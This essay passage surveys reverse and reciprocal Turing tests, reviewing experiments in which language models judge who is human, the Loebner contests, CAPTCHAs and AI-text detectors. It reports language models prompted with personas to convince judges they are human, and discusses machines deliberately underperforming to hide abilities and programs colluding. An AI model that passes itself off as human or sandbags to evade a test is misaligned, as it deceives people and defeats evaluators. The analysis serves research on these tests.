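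A judge in 2016 could therefore have been a very short program with no understanding of trophies, suitcases or people. It would only have had to print questions from a list, mark the answers against a key and name the witness with the lower score as the machine.

French's subcognitive questions allow a more general version. Once somebody has collected a sample of people's answers, a program could use simple arithmetic to find the witness whose answers are closest. The intelligence in the procedure belongs to whoever wrote the questions and to the people who answered them. Block made the same complaint about his table of replies, but here it applies to the judge.

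It's less clear that such a program would meet Watt's condition for long. Language models have since become good at pronoun questions, so the Winograd program would now miss many machines that people might still catch in other ways. Somebody would have to keep replacing the quiz. French's version has the opposite problem, because he expects it to catch every computer that hasn't lived a human life, including any that fool ordinary judges. A judge that good belongs in the third row of the table. French could reply that no machine would ever pass a properly run normal test, in which case the judge would never meet such a pair and couldn't fail on it.

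I don't think these difficulties show that passing the test is evidence of a mind. A program could pass without any naive psychology by using a quiz that discriminates about as well as people do. The objection also matters for whether machines can test humans, because we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a machine is giving its own judgement or administering a test that people wrote. A person who fails under such an examiner may only have scored below an average that the program looked up.

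Watt presented the inverted test modestly, as an intuitive way to look at the judge's role in the game. He said "it could be fun finding out" where trying to build a machine that passes it would lead.

### Walsh's Meta-Turing test

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, wanted to stop machines from winning by trickery. Entrants in Turing-style contests often change the subject when they can't answer, act whimsically, or pose as someone who doesn't speak the language well. These tricks help in the ordinary test because the machine only has to give answers. Walsh proposed a reciprocal test, in which humans and machines judge one another.

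In the simpler version, participants talk in pairs, and each then decides whether the other was human or machine. In the other version, every participant judges every possible pair of one human and one machine. A machine passes if humans consistently mistake it for a human and it reliably identifies the machines that humans recognise as machines.

A machine doesn't have to identify other machines that humans consistently mistake for people. Without this exception, a program that had passed could later fail because somebody improved another program. Walsh also suggests admitting only the best available programs, since an entrant could otherwise submit many weak ones to make its own look good. Another suggestion is to keep apart programs by the same author, which might collude.

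Walsh proposes strict pass marks. When the judge faces one human and one machine, the judge should choose the machine as the human 50 per cent of the time. When the machine is the judge, it should be right every time the other machine is one that humans can spot. In the version with single conversations, no human judge should identify the machine as a machine, and it should call another machine human only if the human judges do too. Walsh admits that these requirements may be too tough, since people aren't perfectly accurate either, and suggests relaxing the 100 per cent requirements to 90.

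Human participants have no pass mark, but the machines' pass mark can be applied to them. Walsh recommends at least a dozen humans and a dozen machines, so each person would face at least 11 human judges. Suppose there are 11, and each independently mistakes one person in ten for a machine. The chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 per cent, so more than two-thirds of the humans would fail the strict rule. About 30 per cent would still fail the relaxed rule, which allows one mistaken judge. The error rate is hypothetical, but even quite good judges would fail a fair number of humans.

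Walsh also proposes rules to make tricks harder. He wants participants to be college-educated adults or machines imitating them, which rules out posing as a child. An outsider could set the topic at intervals, or each player could choose it for half the conversation. He thinks five minutes is too short and suggests thirty, or letting players continue until they feel certain. At thirty minutes per conversation, each of 24 participants would have 23 conversations, or eleven and a half hours of talking. The version with pairs would take far longer, because each participant would have to judge 132 games, not counting the ones they play in.

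Walsh's claim that the test resists simple deceptions depends on combining the two requirements. A bot that dodges questions might look human, but it won't learn much about the other player. Its designer could add the pronoun quiz to catch other machines, but then the bot would be quizzing humans in the middle of a chat, which Walsh says they would "hopefully" notice. In his view, the test therefore guards against the weaknesses of both the ordinary test and the inverted one.

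That seems right for crude tricks. A subtler program could spread the quiz over half an hour of small talk, or ask nothing unusual and analyse the replies in the background, unseen by the other player. The test also still rewards deception, because the machine has to pretend to be a person, but it adds a second task that the machine can't do by deception alone.

Humans and machines both ask questions in the test, but they are scored differently. The machine has to identify the machines "recognised by humans to be machines", so its verdicts are marked against human verdicts, with no corresponding rule for human judges. In the version with pairs, a machine judge that takes the person for the machine loses marks if humans can tell that the other player is a machine. In single conversations, it loses marks for the same mistake only under an optional rule. Neither version counts the mistake against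 the person, so a human who convinces no judges still hasn't failed the test.

Walsh extends the idea to tests in which machines set the problems. In his "meta-Winograd" challenge, each player invents pronoun questions for the others. To stop players from copying questions from a database, the organisers might require particular words, such as "toy" and "grass". The machine's questions are good enough if humans answer at least 90 per cent of them correctly and weak machines score lower.

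In this test, a machine writes an exam and people sit it, which is about as close as Walsh gets to the reverse question. But if the people score 60 per cent, the machine is judged to have written a bad exam, because the rules require humans to do well. That requirement fixes the criterion before the machine writes anything, so the machine sets only the questions.

### Recognition as a two-way relation

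There is also a philosophical case for reciprocal tests that doesn't depend on the problem of trickery. Turing's judge needs only the ordinary ability to tell a thinking being from something that doesn't think. She needn't know anything about computers or have a theory of the mind. If an intelligent person can be expected to have this ability, it's odd that the machine is never tested for it.

According to the argument, intelligence is more like friendship than like redness. A tomato can be red without seeing anything as red, but somebody who doesn't regard you as a friend isn't really your friend, however you feel about them. People use the concept of intelligence to keep track of others who use concepts, including that one, so a serious test has to find out whether the candidate can keep track of such people too.

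On this view, a candidate must recognise intelligence in others and be recognised as intelligent by them, and these judgements must be consistent with each other. A program that told humans from machines by marking a quiz would not be intelligent, even if it never made an error. Being judged intelligent is not enough either, since people have attributed minds to planets.

Two conditions describe how they should fit. Write R(x, y) for "x recognises y as intelligent".

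- Symmetry: if R(x, y), then R(y, x).
- Transitivity: if R(x, y) and R(y, z), then R(x, z). Roughly, if I accept you as a competent judge of who thinks, I should accept those whom you accept.

Together, symmetry and transitivity imply that anyone who recognises someone else also recognises themselves. If x recognises y, symmetry gives R(y, x), and transitivity then gives R(x, x). This is a fact about the relation and not about anybody's psychology, so it does not answer critics who say that the Turing test ignores self-awareness. A machine might have a component that classifies other speakers but nothing that represents the machine itself, and the formula would show only that the machine ought to include itself among those it recognises. The two conditions also allow for somebody who recognises nobody, themselves included, and whom nobody recognises.

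To run such a test, the organisers could have every pair of participants talk twice for five minutes on any topic, and collect all the verdicts at the end. If only one pair talks at a time, this takes 5n(n − 1) minutes for n participants, or seven and a half hours for ten. The organisers then draw an arrow from each participant to everyone that participant recognises, and look for arrows with no return arrow or chains that break off.

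In this test, unlike in the earlier ones, a human can do badly. If a machine recognises a woman as intelligent and she doesn't recognise the machine, she is the one who fails to return the recognition. How to interpret that failure depends on the question the participants answered. If they had to say "human or machine", recognition could fail to be mutual because both judged correctly, since the woman is a human and the machine is a machine. The participants should therefore be asked who is intelligent, but nobody knows the correct answers to that question, so the organisers can't tell whether the woman was prejudiced or the machine was too generous.

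Agreement doesn't settle the matter either. Five humans might recognise only one another and themselves, and five machines might do the same. Both groups would satisfy symmetry and transitivity. The diagram would show two clusters with no arrows between them, but not which cluster is right, or whether both are wrong to exclude the other. Some human groups have recognised their own members as fully rational and denied that others were, and a test based on mutual recognition would have recorded those denials without correcting them.

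I'm also not convinced that intelligence needs recognition as much as this argument assumes. Someone can be very poor at reading other people and still be a good mathematician. A defender can reply that the argument concerns human-like intelligence, the kind we look for in a conversation. That is fair, but it makes the argument much less useful to an examiner that isn't human-like. If such an examiner doesn't recognise us, we could say that it lacks the human concept of intelligence, but it could presumably make the same objection to us about its own concept.

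One way out is to use a standard of intelligence that doesn't depend on resemblance to the examiner. In his history of the Turing test's first fifty years, French credits a 1970s paper by Millar with the first explicit discussion of the test's human bias. Millar thought that computers or Martians should be able to show intelligence through behaviour "well-adapted for achieving their own specific aims". Watt would have been wary of this, because he saw problems with the idea of a general intelligence independent of the human point of view. But Millar's standard would at least let a machine examiner credit people for pursuing their own aims well, even if it saw no mind like its own in them.

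## Experiments with language models as judges of who is human

When Watt proposed his test, no program could follow an ordinary conversation, let alone judge one. Language models can, and since 2024 researchers have given them transcripts of real Turing tests and asked which witnesses were people. The researchers know which witnesses were human, so they can check the models' judgments and compare them with those of the human interrogators.

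### The three-party test behind the newest transcripts

The newest transcripts come from an experiment in which people were the judges. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with two witnesses at once on a split screen. One witness was a person from the same group as the judge, and the other was a machine. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person. Each participant judged four rounds and served as a witness in four others. The median number of messages per round was eight.

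The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's LLaMa 3.1, and ELIZA, the imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. Each language model had instructions to convince the judge that it was human, plus some facts about the game and recent news. In some rounds, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had a persona to adopt, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The pass rates, in per cent, were:

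| Witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

The people who played against GPT-4.5 with its persona therefore had a pass rate of only 27 per cent.

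A machine also reaches 50 per cent if the judges aren't trying, which is why Jones and Bergen included ELIZA. Judges picked the person over ELIZA 77 per cent of the time, so they could tell some machines from people. GPT-4.5 had the strongest result, because careless guessing would not have put it so far above 50 per cent in both groups of judges. LLaMa scored that far above 50 per cent only with the online workers. In a later experiment, every game lasted fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 with the persona had a pass rate of 59 per cent, LLaMa 56 and ELIZA 17.

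Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a person because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit that idea better. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. GPT-4.5 was told to play a slangy nineteen-year-old introvert, and perhaps the people would have matched it if they had been given the same instructions. The models needed the instructions, and Bergen suggests in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that they can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

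The judges' methods also show that their verdicts had little to do with intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reason they gave most often for their choices was the witness's style of writing. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they cited a witness's ignorance of something any AI should know. A person could therefore pass by being ignorant, and a brilliant answer might have counted against them. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test is better understood as a measure of humanlikeness than as a direct measure of intelligence. The same is true when the judge is a machine.

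### GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges

The earlier experiments with machine judges used a simpler test in which each judge questions a single witness. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024), Ishika Rathi and colleagues gave 500 transcripts of such conversations to GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, and people who had not taken part. This was a displaced Turing test, in which the judge sees only the transcript of someone else's questioning.

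The people who had asked the questions were right 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 36.4 per cent for GPT-4 and 31.4 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 judged real people to be human in only 34.8 per cent of cases, but judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human in 70.9 per cent.

GPT-4 seems to have detected a difference between the people and that witness but misinterpreted it. If it had detected no difference and guessed blindly, it would have given them similar pass rates.

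The preprint gives two accuracy figures for the human readers, 48.6 per cent in the results and 58.2 per cent later. The slides for a talk on the work, *GPT 4 is Judged More Human than Humans*, repeat the higher figure. The lower one is almost certainly correct. The abstract of the published version, by Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2025), describes the readers' accuracy as below chance. A later paper by three of the researchers reports a 16.2-point gap in accuracy between live judges and readers, which implies 48.6 per cent for the readers. The preprint also gives 58.2 per cent as the pass rate of the human witnesses, so that figure may have been copied from there by mistake.

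GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58 per cent when it read transcripts one after another instead of each on its own, perhaps because it could compare witnesses. But this trial used only 50 transcripts, of which GPT-4 judged 29 correctly, and a true accuracy in the high forties could have produced the same result.

In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rathi, Bergen and Jones repeated the earlier study with new conversations, this time drawing the live judges and the readers from the same population. The live judges were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of the earlier gap probably came from comparing different kinds of people. It is a little surprising that asking their own questions helped the live judges so little. They may not have known which questions to ask.

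GPT-4o read the same transcripts and was right 49 per cent of the time. It erred in the opposite direction from GPT-4, calling 81 per cent of all witnesses human. It classified 92 per cent of the real people as human, but also did so in 95 per cent of the conversations with a GPT-4o witness instructed to write casually and make spelling mistakes.

People thus passed about 35 per cent of the time with one machine judge and 92 per cent with another from the same company. The conversations were different, but the rates mostly reflect how readily each model classifies a participant as human, rather than how humanlike the people were. Turing's worry about jurors who always answer "machine" applies to both models, except that GPT-4o's bias is towards "human".

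The same bias makes overall accuracy hard to interpret. Of the 616 conversations in the replication, 395 had a machine witness, so a judge who always answered "machine" would have been right 64 per cent of the time, as often as the live judges. A fairer measure is the average of a judge's accuracy on people and its accuracy on machines, on which guessing scores 50 per cent. By this measure the live judges score about 66 per cent, the readers 63 and GPT-4o 59. GPT-4o is still the worst judge, but it is much closer to the human judges than it is on overall accuracy.

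Watt's test depends on how well a machine's verdicts match people's, not on accuracy. Rathi and colleagues measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.20 against the live judges and 0.27 against the readers' majority verdicts. The readers scored 0.43 against the live judges and 0.54 among themselves. So GPT-4o matched people's verdicts less well than other people did, but people didn't agree very well either. Rathi and colleagues doubt that matching any particular person's verdicts is a meaningful standard, and better models won't solve that problem for Watt's test.

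### Models that ask the questions

In these experiments the machine judge uses questions that a human thought of, but *When machines judge humanness*, a 2025 preprint, reports a test in which the machine asks its own. Seven language models, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each put up to ten questions to a hidden witness, who was either a person or another language model. This is one of the few experiments in which people have taken a test that a machine made up as it went along.

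The models asked most often about emotions, memory and behaviour. The human participants rated the questions' difficulty at 4.65 out of 10 on average and their relevance somewhat higher. A session took them nearly nineteen minutes.

In 238 tests, the models identified a machine witness as a machine only three times. On average, they gave machines a 0.88 probability of being human, compared with 0.78 for people. They most often justified a verdict by citing the authenticity of the witness's personality or emotions, which suggests that their ratings favoured the sort of answer language models write well. A person who gave a short, flat reply about grief could easily have received a lower rating.

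The people got fairly high scores, but these are weak evidence that a judge can identify humans when it scores machines even higher. The models were free to ask anything, but people had set the question they had to answer, which was whether the witness was human.

### Inverse Turing Bench

By 2026 some language models had become much better judges. In June 2026, *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues) turned transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiment into a standard test for machine judges, with a public leaderboard. The test contains 557 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same human judge talks to a person in one conversation and a machine in the other, and the machine judge has to say which is which. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a tendency to answer "human" no longer matters because exactly one conversation in each pair is with a person.

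GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, did best and was right in 89.41 per cent of pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, scored 77.92 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.94 per cent. The people who had held the original conversations were right in 54.58 per cent of the same pairs, even though they could ask whatever they liked and the models could only read the conversations.

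Older and smaller models did badly. GPT-4 scored 48.29 per cent and GPT-3.5 scored 39.86, which is too far below half to be chance. Like GPT-4 in the 2024 experiment, GPT-3.5 was systematically wrong, so reversing its answers would make it more accurate than most people. More reasoning made little consistent difference. Between no reasoning and the maximum, Opus 4.6 gained less than half a point and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 lost almost five.

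The persona had a much larger effect. Here is how often each judge found the person, in per cent, depending on whether the machine in the pair had one:

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.80 | 59.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.36 | 57.56 |
| People who asked the questions | 68.53 | 39.85 |

Opus 4.6 made hardly any mistakes when the machine had no persona instructions, but it did only modestly better than chance when the machine was told to be a nerdy, relaxed student. Its overall score of 78 per cent averages these two results, so it depends heavily on how many personas the benchmark included. All the personas were also versions of one character, and it is unknown whether the models would do as badly against a different one, such as a retired plumber.

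GPTZero was about equally accurate with and without the persona. But it identified the person in only 59.02 per cent of the pairs with ELIZA, whereas Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so in all of them. ELIZA is by far the crudest of the machines, and most human judges had recognised it as a machine.

### Detection without a model of minds

The failure on ELIZA makes sense given how GPTZero works. Hager and colleagues class it with the detectors that rely on token probabilities, a token being a word or a piece of one. Such a detector can run a language model over a finished text and check how predictable the text was. One simple score is the average log-probability,

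(1/n) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens and each probability depends on the tokens before it. Language models tend to write what a language model would expect, so a high score points to a machine. People make odder choices and get lower scores. ELIZA's stock replies don't have the statistical fingerprint of a language model. Hager and colleagues accordingly call GPTZero more of an LLM detector than an AI detector.

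The shy-student persona doesn't fool GPTZero because slang changes the witness's apparent personality more than it changes the statistics GPTZero uses. A judge that relies on personality will notice the persona.

Hager and colleagues caution that a high score on their own benchmark is no evidence of naive psychology if a program that doesn't represent anybody's beliefs or feelings gets the highest score. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on labelled pairs. It reached 78.46 per cent on pairs it hadn't seen, about the same as Opus 4.6. A program that only counted the words in the witnesses' replies reached 47.04 per cent, so the cues go beyond vocabulary, but nothing suggests that finding them takes much insight into people.

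Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, found something similar on a larger scale. They collected answers from people and machines on six tasks, including conversation, picture captions and word association, and had 1,916 people and 10 programs judge whether each answer came from a person or a machine. Simple trained programs were better judges than the people. How well a machine imitated people was also almost unrelated to its scores on the usual AI benchmarks, which is further evidence that humanlikeness and ability are separate.

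Of these experiments, their word association task comes closest to French's subcognitive questions. The judge saw a cue word and a one-word response. People recognised human responses as human 58 per cent of the time and machine responses as machine-made 47 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. They were best at catching Word2Vec, an older program that learns from which words occur near one another, and worst at catching GPT-3. That fits Turney's view that text contains a good deal of subcognitive knowledge. But each judgement rested on one word, whereas French's judge would compare hundreds of answers with a polled average.

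Watt's pass condition has some merit here because it concerns the pattern of a judge's verdicts, and GPTZero's pattern is very different from people's. GPTZero identifies the persona witnesses as machines, though people mostly took them for human, and often mistakes ELIZA for a human, though people mostly identified it correctly. It had the highest accuracy but would score poorly on agreement with people. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come closer to the human pattern, since the persona that misled people also misled them, but they are also better than people at the task and so fail Watt's condition as he wrote it. Scoring by agreement would exclude GPTZero, but not a program trained to predict human verdicts.

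### Newer judges and older witnesses

The best language models on the benchmark also had the advantage of being newer than the machines they judged. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa 3.1 had been producing text for a year or more before Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 came out, and some of that text probably ended up in the newer models' training data. Hager and colleagues think this may explain part of the result.

The earlier experiments fit that explanation. GPT-4 judged GPT-4, GPT-4o judged GPT-4o, and seven models questioned one another. All these judges faced witnesses of roughly their own generation, and all did badly. But being newer than the witnesses isn't enough, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that also came out after every witness on the benchmark, scored below 50 per cent. General ability must matter too, and the experiments so far can't separate its effect from that of being newer. Researchers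 would have to test new judges on new witnesses, both from the judge's own family of models and from others, to separate the two.

Some later models may have been trained on the conversations they were asked to judge, including the answers, because Jones and Bergen put the full transcripts of their experiment online. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, DistilBERT's result suggests how much it could have helped, since training on a few hundred labelled pairs was enough to bring that far weaker model level with Opus 4.6.

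## Contests, CAPTCHAs and detectors in which people are taken for machines

People mistaken for machines in an experiment are usually not harmed. But a website may shut out a visitor who fails its CAPTCHA, and a student may face a cheating charge because a detector attributed their essay to a machine. These tests don't claim to measure intelligence, though a person's knowledge and writing skill can affect the result. Sometimes knowing more or writing better makes a person more likely to be taken for a machine.

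### Humans in the Loebner contests

The Loebner Prize was a competition for programs designed to pass for people. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, where Shieber was a referee. Ten members of the public spent about seven minutes typing messages to each of six programs and two hidden humans, called confederates. The organisers had planned for four confederates, but equipment failures left two.

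Each witness kept to one topic. Cynthia Clay chose Shakespeare and Lisette Gozo chose women's clothing. The judges ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

On average, the judges ranked both women above all the programs, but some took Clay for a computer. At least one reasoned that no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Shieber counts three judges who made this mistake, while Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, counted two.

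Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, also gives the figure as two. Clay told him in an interview that she hadn't worried whether people would think her human, because she was glad to talk about Shakespeare for three hours. Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play, and she named a different one each time to keep herself interested. She also warned them that it was bad luck to name "the Scottish play", and found the "s" sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches "snaky".

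The scoring may have contributed to the mistake. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were human, and after the equipment failures there were exactly two. A judge who followed the instructions and called a woman a computer therefore also had to call a computer human. Five judges took the winning program for a person. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsensical replies counted as on topic.

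Epstein later said that two judges had drawn their line after a single witness, against the instructions. If he meant that they named only one human, each of them had to label at least one of the women a computer. By his count, that would account for every such error. Clay's knowledge may explain why those judges didn't rank her first, but where they drew the line may explain why they labelled her a computer.

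Judges in the 2003 contest at the University of Surrey could talk about anything. Shah and Henry, in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, report that nine judges scored two humans and eight programs on a scale where 1 meant "definitely a machine" and 4 meant "probably a human". The woman averaged 3.87 and the man 3.67. Both beat every program, but neither averaged 4. One judge gave the man a 1 and gave Jabberwock, the winning program, a 4.

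Shah and Henry then gave four of the conversations to 99 schoolchildren and undergraduates, each of whom read one. Of the 31 who read the man's conversation with one judge, 19 took him for a machine. Of the 25 who read his conversation with the judge who had given him a 1, only 4 took him for a machine, but 19 thought the judge was one. Yet when 24 others read the same judge's conversation with Jabberwock, 19 recognised the judge as human.

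These figures show that the same person can seem human in one conversation and mechanical in another. They don't show how often people are taken for machines in general, because Shah and Henry picked conversations that went wrong. Shah and Henry suspect that boredom, tiredness and the artificial setting make people write stiffly. They call mistaking a person for a machine the confederate effect. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* analyses more examples from a 2012 event at Bletchley Park.

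Shah and Henry recorded some of the readers' reasons. One child thought the man was a machine "because he knows a lot", and another because he sounded "really intelligent". Clay's judge had reasoned in much the same way. Similarly, Jones and Bergen's judges later took ignorance as a sign of being human. Seibel remarked in passing, "It's not clear what it means if a human is judged a computer", but in Clay's case it seems to have meant that she knew more than a judge expected of a person.

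### CAPTCHAs

Machines test people most often through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* cites them as an everyday case of AI systems telling humans from bots. In a typical CAPTCHA, the visitor types distorted letters or picks out the pictures that contain a bus. A program sets the puzzle, marks the answer and admits or blocks the visitor, but people chose the ability being tested, one they expected humans to have and programs to lack.

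Later evidence has gone against that expectation. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles and colleagues had 1,400 people solve a total of 14,000 CAPTCHAs of kinds then used on popular websites, and compared the results with published figures for programs. People were about 50 to 85 per cent accurate, depending on the puzzle type and setting, while programs were 85 to 100 per cent accurate.

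Newer puzzles restored some of the difference between people and machines for a while. Luo and colleagues, in *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), tested general-purpose AI agents on twenty types of CAPTCHA. People solved 93.3 per cent and the best agent 40 per cent. This doesn't contradict the first study, because its programs specialised in one type of puzzle, while these agents had to handle all twenty. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so the difference has probably shrunk.

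When programs solve a CAPTCHA more often than people do, failing it suggests that a visitor is a person, which is the opposite of how the result is usually read. If people solve it 80 per cent of the time and programs 98 per cent, people fail one time in five and programs one time in fifty. On a site that gets equal numbers of each, a visitor who fails is ten times as likely to be a person as a program, but the site will still turn that visitor away.

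Designers can make the puzzles harder, but this also shuts out more people, and picture puzzles already shut out blind visitors, however capable they are. An "invisible" CAPTCHA instead estimates from a visitor's behaviour whether they are human, often without setting a puzzle. Someone who fails may not know which of their actions looked mechanical.

### Accusations by AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector classifies writing as human or machine-generated, usually without any conversation with the writer. Many detectors have used predictable text as a sign of machine authorship. But people writing in a second language tend to use more common words and simpler sentences, which make their text more predictable, so a detector can wrongly label it as machine-generated.

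Liang and colleagues measured this effect in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) by running seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors classified nearly all the American essays correctly. On average, they wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays as machine-written, and 18 were flagged by all seven.

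Liang and colleagues next had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with a richer vocabulary, closer to a native speaker's. The detectors then classified more of the essays as human-written, and the average false-alarm rate fell to about 12 per cent.

The 61 per cent figure comes from a small sample and from detectors of early 2023, and the best commercial detectors have improved greatly since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three of them with an open-source detector on nearly 2,000 human passages and on machine-written counterparts. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, made almost no errors in either direction, while the open-source detector flagged so many human passages as machine-written that it would be unfit for serious use. The other two commercial detectors included GPTZero, the best judge on Inverse Turing Bench. The passages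 came from sources such as news articles, novels, reviews and résumés, so the study doesn't show how second-language students would fare.

Some people are also good at detecting AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell and colleagues had five such users judge 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article.

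Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false accusations if most of the writers are honest. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which people wrote 900 and machines wrote 100. The detector flags 2 per cent of the human essays and 90 per cent of the machine essays:

- false accusations: 0.02 × 900 = 18
- correct accusations: 0.90 × 100 = 90

The university therefore accuses 108 students, 18 of whom wrote their own essays. Although an honest student has a 2 per cent chance of being accused, about 17 per cent of the accused students are honest. That share depends on how common cheating is. If machines had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would make about 20 false accusations and 18 correct ones, so more than half of the accused would be innocent.

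A university that knows only the average false-alarm rate also cannot tell whether some groups of honest students are accused more often than others. Suppose that 90 of the 900 honest students write in a second language and have a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent, while the other 810 have a rate of 1 per cent. The overall rate is still 2 per cent, or 18 false accusations, but about ten of them fall on the tenth of honest students who write in a second language.

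### Recognising people by their limits

In *Capability Inversion*, the economist Gans (2025) argues that a good test should look for what people do badly, in ways that machines misjudge, whereas CAPTCHA designers looked for something people do well. He reasons that a machine can seem more human by performing below its ability, as Turing expected his machine to do with arithmetic, but it can't perform above its ability. To hide a strength, it needs an accurate estimate of how badly people perform. If it overestimates them, it will hold back too little and do "suspiciously well". Gans calls an area where this happens a capability inversion domain.

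He concludes that a machine can't reliably pass an optimally designed test if it significantly overestimates people in even one area. Suppose, for illustration, that people solve a certain kind of puzzle 60 per cent of the time. A machine that could solve every one estimates the figure at 90 per cent, so it deliberately gets one puzzle in ten wrong. The judge sets 20 puzzles and calls anyone who solves 16 or more a machine. If each puzzle is independent of the others, the judge will identify the machine about 96 per cent of the time and mistake a person for a machine about 5 per cent of the time. More puzzles would make the two easier to tell apart.

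The machine could avoid detection by learning the true figure and aiming for 60 per cent. Gans expects some misjudgements to last even as AI improves, because it's hard to learn about failure from examples of success, and because machines lack people's experience of having a body. French had made a similar point about the fingers that won't separate. The argument also requires the judge to have better information about human limits than the machine has. If researchers publish the figures, a machine may learn them from the same papers as the judge. Gans's claim is more convincing for failings nobody has measured yet, but the judge can't easily use those either.

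The judge will mistake the best human solvers, those who solve 16 or more puzzles, for machines. A judge can make this mistake rare by choosing tasks that almost everyone fails, but the rule still penalises exceptional ability, as it did with Clay. Such a test could be excellent at recognising humans, but it would be useless for measuring their intelligence.

### How rational language models take people to be

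Gans's argument depends on machines overestimating people, and *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that some do. The study used a large collection of human choices between gambles. In a typical problem, a person might choose between a certain $5 and a 50 per cent chance of $12. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so the risky option is worth $6 on average. A person who maximised expected value would take the gamble, but many people prefer the certain money.

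Liu and colleagues asked five language models to predict what people had chosen in nearly 10,000 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the choice of higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions matched the human choices less well, at 0.61. Among models that reasoned in steps, the more capable ones generally predicted more rational choices. The correlation with expected value was 0.57 for the smallest, Llama-3-8B, and 0.80 for its larger version.

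Without the reasoning, the models also predicted poorly, but this time because they sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys. It predicted that monkeys would choose less rationally than people, and these predictions were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

One suggested explanation is that models learn from articles and books whose editors have removed many of the mistakes. This resembles Gans's point about learning from successes. But people also assume that others choose rationally. In a second task, the models inferred what somebody liked from the set of objects that person had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, because both treated the choice as rational.

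This complicates Gans's test, because a human judge who goes by intuition may share the machine's overestimate of human rationality and find its excessively rational choices natural. To catch the machine, the judge would need a record of what people actually choose, and a program could apply that record as well as a person could.

Later researchers have approached the same question with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked that out too, the best guess is about 22, then 15, and after k steps it is 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0. Perfectly rational players who know that everyone else is perfectly rational will all choose 0, but against ordinary people 0 usually loses.

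In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of game with language models. They used five popular models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to HSE University, where several of the researchers work. TechWorldBD's *AI models overestimate human rationality in strategic games* (2025) reports that the models tended to expect people to reason more strategically than most do.

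Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, told 28 models in a guessing game that their opponents were humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you", with 50 trials of each. Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI opponents, typically 0 compared with 20 against humans. Kim concludes that these 21 models rank themselves as the most rational, other AIs next and humans last.

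The gap between humans and AIs was large, but the evidence that the models ranked themselves above other AIs is weaker. Only eight of the 21 had a lower median guess against models like themselves, although the average guess was slightly lower for nearly all of them. Kim calls the ability to adjust to different opponents self-awareness. A simpler explanation for most of the adjustment is that the models have absorbed the idea from human writing that computers are logical and people are not.

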